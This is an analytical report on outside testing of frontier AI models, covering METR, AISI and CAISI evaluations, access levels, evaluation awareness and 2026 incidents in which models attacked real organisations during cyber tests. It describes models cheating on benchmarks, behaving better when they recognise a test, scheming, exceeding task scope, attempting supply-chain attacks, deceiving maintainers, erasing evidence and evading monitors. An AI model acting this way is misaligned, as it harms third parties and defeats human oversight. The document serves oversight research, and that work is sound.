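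METR also had more trouble with the measurement itself. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
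| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR relied more on OpenAI's measurements as its own became less informative.

### Access levels and the European Code of Practice

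Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, that can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not spell out what each involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels (AL) to match. Each level includes everything in the one before:

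| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Outputs and chain of thought, checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters switched off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, the company's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, state of the art | Retraining on the evaluators' own data, probabilities behind each word, filter scores | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
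| AL3, more innovative | All internals, retraining towards a goal of the evaluators' choice, full access to filters | Composition of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues call the first level, AL1, black-box access, although it includes the chain of thought, which Brundage and colleagues count as grey-box. AL1 therefore gives much more access than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum for signatories, AL2 suitable for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 suitable when the decision to release depends on the outside results. They admit that the Code can be read in other ways.

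METR's work on GPT-5 roughly fits AL1. METR had access to the model for four weeks (20 business days), could read its chain of thought, and had OpenAI's assurances about the company's own tests. Nothing OpenAI has published about the GPT-5 tests indicates that outsiders could retrain the model or study its internals, as AL2 and AL3 would require.

Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4 probably fell short of AL1. That level includes access to an early checkpoint, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together with Opus 4. If Apollo also had only a week with Opus 4, it got about a quarter of the time considered appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute later had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

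OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, falls in between. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that outside testers' longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks but no more than three. The deepest access was to a version without safety training or filters. OpenAI capped queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers.

Having only a week seriously limits the quality of a test. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Extra information also does little to help evaluators if they have no time to read it.

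### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers have the staff and tools that outside testers often lack. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's models, all of which were already public. Each company used the other's API with some of the outer filters relaxed. Anthropic could not run tests that require access to a model's private reasoning.

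Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models with an agent that invented scenarios and held long conversations. They found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. These two models gave detailed help with making improvised bombs or planning terrorist attacks when the system prompt encouraged it, often after a simple direct request. OpenAI's safeguards outside the models might have stopped some of this in its products.

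Every model except o3 also struggled with sycophancy to some degree. In extreme cases, models validated a simulated user's apparent delusions. They usually disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help, but became encouraging after a few turns if the user ignored this. This was most common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, although the latter's system card had reported no serious sycophancy. The finding came from long conversations, where families suing OpenAI say much of the harm occurred. OpenAI decided to add delusions to its standard safety tests two months after Anthropic published the result, but it is unclear whether the exchange influenced that decision.

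On Claude, OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Claude models were best at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it, slightly ahead of o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** They resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Factual questions.** They refused as many as 70%, which avoided errors but also made them less useful. The OpenAI models refused less and made more things up.
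- **Scheming.** Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than off, and o4-mini was similarly weak.

The result on scheming gives some outside support to Anthropic's belief that the released Claude Opus 4 behaved like other models in use. The support is limited because OpenAI used its own tests and compared the model with only a few others.

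Each company chose its own tests, and each saw the other's results before publication. Neither tried to compare the models precisely, because each knew its own models much better. The exchange came too late to serve as a check on release, since millions of people were already using these models. It was more useful for finding gaps in each company's own testing. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results mostly matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, but that some scenarios covered areas OpenAI did not normally test.

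### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This assumption fails if a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better as a result.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to follow written rules against deception. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested (up from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini), so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests.

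To find out whether recognising a test affected o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its chain of thought. Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

The researchers also compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The share of test runs in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In March 2026 OpenAI identified this run as part of the original training of o3. It found the increase only in alignment tests, while the rate in capability tests stayed at zero. OpenAI's more recent training runs have shown a similar growth in metagaming,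 the company's term for reasoning about how a model will be graded or monitored.

A safety test can understate misbehaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls by two-thirds, to 2.8%, while the rate in real use is still 10%.

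In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted covertly in 2.5% of runs, about half the rate of o3. This result is hard to interpret because GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of runs and recognised an alignment test in 14%. Apollo first reported that GPT-5 deceived less when it recognised a test, and took this as a sign that recognition improved its behaviour. Apollo withdrew that claim after a better analysis showed that differences between the test scenarios explained the pattern, but it still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves worse in real use.

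Counting how often a model writes about being tested also gives only a lower limit on how often it is aware of being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while detectors applied to its internal activity found unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Another Anthropic method, which translates internal activity into text, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These figures come from different methods and test sets, so they do not form a trend, but they suggest that an outsider who reads only the chain of thought will miss most of the awareness.

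The low figure for the released o3 is ambiguous in the same way. In a test that pressures the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

### Deeper access and the reasons for limiting it

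Apollo Research concluded in May 2026 that outside evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every result based only on a model's outputs. With AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, it asked companies to give evaluators access to the raw chain of thought, the model's internal activity, retraining and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wanted evaluators to be able to suppress a model's recognition of tests. When Anthropic did this in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argued that outsiders should have the same kinds of access as a company's own testers unless the company can show that they do not need it.

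Apollo sells such evaluations and would benefit from better access, but its main argument does not depend on this interest. In the experiments with planted faults, retraining exposed one sandbagging model, while tools for studying internals added little on the hardest models. On that evidence, the retraining in AL2 would help evaluators sooner than full access to internals, although examining internals is currently the only way to detect awareness that a model does not put into words.

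Companies have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access to their models. Evaluators who can retrain a model and study its filters learn how to get around its safeguards, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. The probabilities a model assigns to each word can reveal parts of its design. A version without safety training would help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may accidentally pass secrets between them. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and longer tests can delay a release. OpenAI says that by default it gives testers models intended for public release, and allows deeper access only when the test requires it and under strict security.

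Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these risks through measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, and tests on company premises. They therefore consider AL2 clearly feasible. They found that OpenAI had offered several parts of it separately in earlier years, including retraining and word probabilities.

OpenAI had the power to block METR's conclusions about risk. Security does not justify that power, because a right to remove specific secrets would protect the company just as well.

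## Security tests by government institutes and contractors

In 2025 two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with deeper access than most outside testers get. They looked for ways past the safeguards, reported what they found and tested again after the repairs. In 2026, some tests of hacking ability by AISI and others by a private contractor led models to attack real people and companies.

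CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Companies take part voluntarily, as they do in Britain, and CAISI's position is insecure. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also hand over new models before deployment. Within a week the department had removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Congress had not yet given the centre a permanent legal basis and that a newly appointed director had left shortly after taking the post.

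### Finding, fixing and retesting in 2025

The quickest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, and the team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it later demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

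That day was only the time it took to repair the flaws, which were in a product people already used. OpenAI did not say how long the flaws had been there, but ChatGPT Agent had come out only that July. A team that ran out of time after its first analysis would have reported both flaws as harmless.

AISI's work on biological misuse took longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many forbidden questions. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of the usual refusals, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so testers could examine one layer without first getting through the others. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened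 the safeguards after each round, and AISI then attacked the new version.

AISI's testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected its policy enforcement and retrained some of its filters. Towards the end of the testing, AISI could still get past the full set of safeguards, but only with sophisticated methods and after setting off many alarms. OpenAI expects those alarms would lead it to ban a real attacker before the attack was ready.

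This works better if the company can link an attacker's accounts. Suppose that each alarm has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, and that developing an attack sets off 200 alarms. If they all come from one account, the chance of a ban is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If they are spread evenly across 20 accounts that OpenAI fails to connect, each account sets off ten alarms and has an 82% chance of avoiding a ban.

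Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses against jailbreaks. Testers could read internal documents about the safeguards and see the classifier's score for each attempt, so they knew immediately how close they had come to succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic fixed several individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the design itself, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

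OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025. AISI welcomed both and referred readers to them, so serious exaggeration is unlikely. But neither company published attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

Jailbreaks suit repeated testing because a tester can show that one works and later check whether it still does. A hidden goal like those in the auditing games is much harder to retest. Both companies changed their safeguards because of the institutes' work, but neither reported postponing or cancelling a release.

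### AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI also measures how well models can hack. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. As models get better at hacking, it matters more whether they stay within the limits of a task.

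When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A blog post by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, contrasts these figures with less favourable outside findings that OpenAI included in the system card but left out of its launch announcement. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, AISI had found that Astra took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases even when the instructions stated the scope explicitly.

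AISI published its own account on 28 September. In simulations, Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victims rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

OpenAI's 0% and AISI's finding come from different tests, so both can be correct. The increase over earlier models could reflect greater skill, greater willingness to attack, or both, since an equally willing but less skilled model might find fewer opportunities. The distinction hardly matters to a potential victim, but a developer needs to know which changed to decide what to correct.

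There is no public sign that these findings changed the release. OpenAI had some of them when it launched Astra, 25 days before AISI published its account. OpenAI restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, but it based its judgement that those abilities were critical on its own investigation.

### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

Two months before it published the Astra results, AISI saw a model attempt a supply-chain attack outside a simulation. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to break in and find a protected piece of data. Staff ran seven models on the ranges a total of 122 times. They switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and gave the models open internet access to download tools.

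AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. One maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but thought that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance had stopped them.

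Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are unreliable estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs affected each other. One agent left messages and materials online, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), the one Sol run with unsanctioned actions also used something that another company's agent had left behind.

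AISI's own choices contributed to agents going out of bounds. It had listed which networks the agents could attack, but had not told them what they could do on the open internet. Mistakes in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible by the intended route. These problems don't explain every case, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had all the information they needed.

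AISI had already seen warning signs. In April, it had described an agent that, from inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment), worked out which organisation was running it. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It conceded that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

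Security staff noticed unusual traffic from a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Detection took up to three days because AISI had no live monitoring of the test runs and relied on its general security monitoring to raise the alarm. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after the discovery, and AISI told the public the next day.

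AISI is now adding tighter network controls to its cyber ranges, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff have to justify internet access each time and check that a task can be solved as intended. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, and an update on the security changes, which described work still to be done.

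### Real companies entered during contractors' tests

AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately. Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability for several AI developers, ran the other tests that came to light that summer. In those tests, models had an internet connection that they were not supposed to have. In the cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

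After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic could reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

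Disclosures by other developers followed:

| Models | When it happened | How it came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | From April 2026 | Anthropic's review, 23–24 July; public on 30 July | Halt to cyber tests on 23 July, notice to Irregular and the organisations from 27 July, more monitoring, stricter checks on contractors |
| Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Google confirmed it after the other three developers' disclosures | Irregular's repairs to its test environments |
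| OpenAI models | Before 29 July 2026 | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; public on 4 August | Pause in the tests, new safeguards, a review of how OpenAI works with outside testers |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Before August 2026 | Press report and Meta's confirmation, 5–6 August | Investigation by Meta, with a promise to publish more |

Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to Willison (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's model also changed a company's internal systems. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta plans to publish more once it has established the facts, according to Ticong (2026) in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

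The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 realised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. A newer internal research model stopped when it recognised that it had entered a real company's systems.

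Anthropic said this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three incidents were too few to establish it. AISI's results are another reason for caution, since Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and took almost all the unsanctioned actions in July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the main problem to one scenario about a fictional company. Staff had chosen a name they believed nobody used, but it belonged to a real website. Models from several customers then attacked that website in a small fraction of runs. This fits OpenAI's account and Anthropic's most serious case. Closing the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's other two cases, but a better name would not, because they came from different scenarios.

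The problem was also larger because the developers relied on the same contractor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are competitors, but all four used Irregular, and each had an incident in its tests.

### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for at least 12 weeks. Six of 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six.

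Automated monitoring is difficult for a different reason. An attempted break-in is a warning sign in ordinary use, but every run in these tests consisted of attempted break-ins. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the sound runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms, compared with six real cases. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor that checks whether traffic is leaving the permitted network avoids much of this difficulty because it does not have to judge whether an attack is legitimate.

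Time pressure probably made careful checks less likely. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. A source also told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the developers and testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run.

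In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It also paused some training and made organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Irregular remained an outside tester and later assessed Astra's hacking ability in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

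### Realistic tests and containment

Testers have good reasons to give a model internet access. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so a model that can do neither may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers switch off the classifiers for the same reason. But together these two choices remove most of what normally keeps a capable model from doing damage, and the people who bear the risk have not agreed to take part in the test.

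Realism also affects what the model believes. In Irregular's tests, the usual problem of evaluation awareness was reversed, since models often mistook real companies for part of an exercise and attacked them. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated therefore makes it more dangerous if that is false. Anthropic thinks that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such instructions would be an easy improvement, but they can't replace a technical barrier, because AISI found that Astra sometimes ignored explicit limits.

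Testers can also allow connections only to the sites a task requires. AISI already used such controls in its other evaluations. They take work to set up, and they may block a route that a real attacker would use, so the test can still understate a model's ability. A complete simulation is safer, and AISI's test of Astra showed that it can still bring out unrequested attacks. However, a model may detect that the environment is artificial.

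### RUSI's proposals for secure access

Two months before the incidents became public, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published proposals for giving outsiders safe access to frontier AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google, one of the companies that would have to grant access, supported the project. The proposals cover evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators.

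Hurel and colleagues start from a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear for their security, and evaluators then lack the information they need. They sort the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login credentials
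- access that persists when it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues then pair these dangers with six types of access, which range from sending queries to seeing a model's internals, training data or computing infrastructure, and give each combination an indicative severity rating. A developer that might otherwise refuse deep access altogether can use the resulting matrix to choose precautions for a particular test. For each danger, they suggest technical, procedural or contractual measures and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. They also want the industry to agree on common terms and levels of access, adopt shared security standards, and revise the framework as threats change.

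This framework would have helped clarify how responsibility was divided between Irregular and its customers. But its categories mainly concern what could happen to the model or what people could do with it, and none clearly covers a model that attacks a third party during a test.

Some security principles still apply. One is least privilege, which means giving each user only the access a task requires. This principle would have ruled out an open internet connection by default if it had been applied to the model as well as to the evaluator. Another is to assume that a breach will happen and limit the damage in advance. Similarly, AISI wrote in August that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

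Irregular is preparing a white paper on safe testing, with OpenAI's participation. In August, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk evaluations of Astra. Testers need better controls, but a developer that sets them on its own could restrict what its testers can find. Common standards like those Hurel and colleagues propose would make such restrictions harder to impose.

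## METR's 2026 assessment of four AI companies

The outside tests described so far mostly examined one model or product at a time, close to its release. In February 2026 METR began a broader assessment of whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and came out on 19 May.

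The report is about "rogue deployments", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent with a programming task might start copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them running after the task ends. METR concluded that internal agents at the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could have made one robust enough to withstand strong security and monitoring.

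### Why METR assessed companies

METR assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole, in a process it can repeat at regular intervals regardless of release schedules. It did so because staff may already have used a model for weeks before its release, so an assessment at release comes too late to catch the risks of internal deployment. Such an assessment also misses any model that the company never releases.

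Brundage and colleagues give a more general reason for looking at whole companies. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and mistakes it for a conclusion about the whole. This can happen in four ways:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product, while an internal tool with broader permissions poses a greater risk.
- After the audit, the company changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions, and the result no longer describes the system in use.
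- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets tools and works through a long series of steps.
- The auditor checks the security of the public product, while the model's weights are on a poorly protected server.

Periodic assessments also leave gaps. If METR assessed a company every six months, the company could introduce a new model the day after one assessment and use it for almost six months before the next. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of what changes daily.

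### From private access to a public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR also drew on system cards, published research and its own tests.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

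Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, so METR opened the report by stating that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers can learn from such a statement whether they are missing something essential without learning what it is. However, METR alone judged what was important, and it did not mark where it had removed some details that supported its main claims.

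### Means, motive and opportunity

METR based its assessment on six key facts, which it grouped under means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective might assess a suspect. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarised the findings and the evidence behind them:

| | Main findings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harm could agents do? | They did significant engineering work inside the companies. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, company information on how staff used agents |
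| Motive: would they try? | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. | Recorded incidents, incentives in training, the companies' own red teaming |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, which made monitoring likely to work. Monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool them. | Information on model design and monitoring, tests of models without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning |

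The agents' technical skill depended on how easily they could check their work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, but it can compare its program with the original and try again. Agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. An agent hiding from investigators gets much less feedback and may not discover a mistake until someone shuts it down.

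To assess motive, METR relied heavily on what agents had actually done. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves more permissions or fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. METR rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and on how much it deceived people or concealed evidence.

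Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to use particular software but did the task another way and inserted code to erase the evidence. In another case, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its task despite instructions not to cheat.

METR drew the incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in its own tests. The 44 incidents do not give a rate, because nobody counted all the tasks in which an agent could have misbehaved. A company that searched its records more carefully would also have had more incidents to report. But the incidents are good evidence that such behaviour occurred, and the ones from ordinary work avoid much of the uncertainty about whether a model acts differently in a test. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations and to benchmarks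 that try to measure a model's inclinations.

In most of these cases, the agent seemed to be trying to finish a task or make it look finished. That is less alarming than a plan to seize power, but an agent could also start a rogue deployment for an ordinary reason, such as needing more computing power to finish its work.

The finding on opportunity depends largely on how the models reason. According to METR, none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. A complicated plan would therefore probably leave traces in the chain of thought. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained their models to make this reasoning look legible. Such training would have made the reasoning weaker evidence.

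Those traces help only if a person or an AI system reads them, and much of the agents' activity went without human review. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a US Senate subcommittee that agents work so fast and do so much that detailed human supervision is often impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

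METR concluded that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running while the company made stopping it a high priority. Both conclusions apply to a company that is already suspicious. They are much less reassuring about a small rogue deployment that nobody is looking for, so the detection lag matters here too.

The reassurance also rests mainly on what agents could not yet do. METR expected this to change, and warned that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months. In a passage that Futurism quotes, METR based this forecast on companies not strengthening their alignment, security and monitoring.

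### Limits that METR acknowledged

Any company could have left the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its information. METR offered this option to keep good working relationships with the companies, and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

An industry can look safer than it is when companies withdraw from an assessment without readers being told. Suppose ten companies begin the assessment, four have a serious problem, and two of those four withdraw. Readers then see results for eight companies, two of which have a serious problem, so the apparent rate is 25% when the true rate is 40%.

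METR also admitted that it objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. The public learned that the quality of monitoring varied, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises. It depends on the companies mainly for access, since they pay it nothing but let it use their models for free, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. A commenter on the report's summary argued that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* called for Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory, which could prevent companies from withdrawing silently.

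### How the companies responded

All four companies accepted a public report they could not veto, which was a real concession compared with METR's earlier agreements. The clearest later responses came from Anthropic and OpenAI and mostly concerned access.

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said their findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors.

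METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR's greater access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed, but outsiders had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

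### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues offer a way to judge how much trust such a report deserves. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what evaluators need to test a model. The assurance levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, and the higher ones cover the whole company:

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence | Confidence |
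|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, chain of thought, control over filters, some internal information | The auditor's own tests, limited red teaming, documents, interviews with key staff | Can reveal glaring problems in one system, but takes the company's statements largely on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeated company tests, extensive red teaming, checks of practice against policy and of tested models against deployed ones | Can reveal negligence and selective reporting in the areas sampled, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
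| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, training data, any process or decision, internal communications about safety | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Can reveal most concealment, including major secret training runs |
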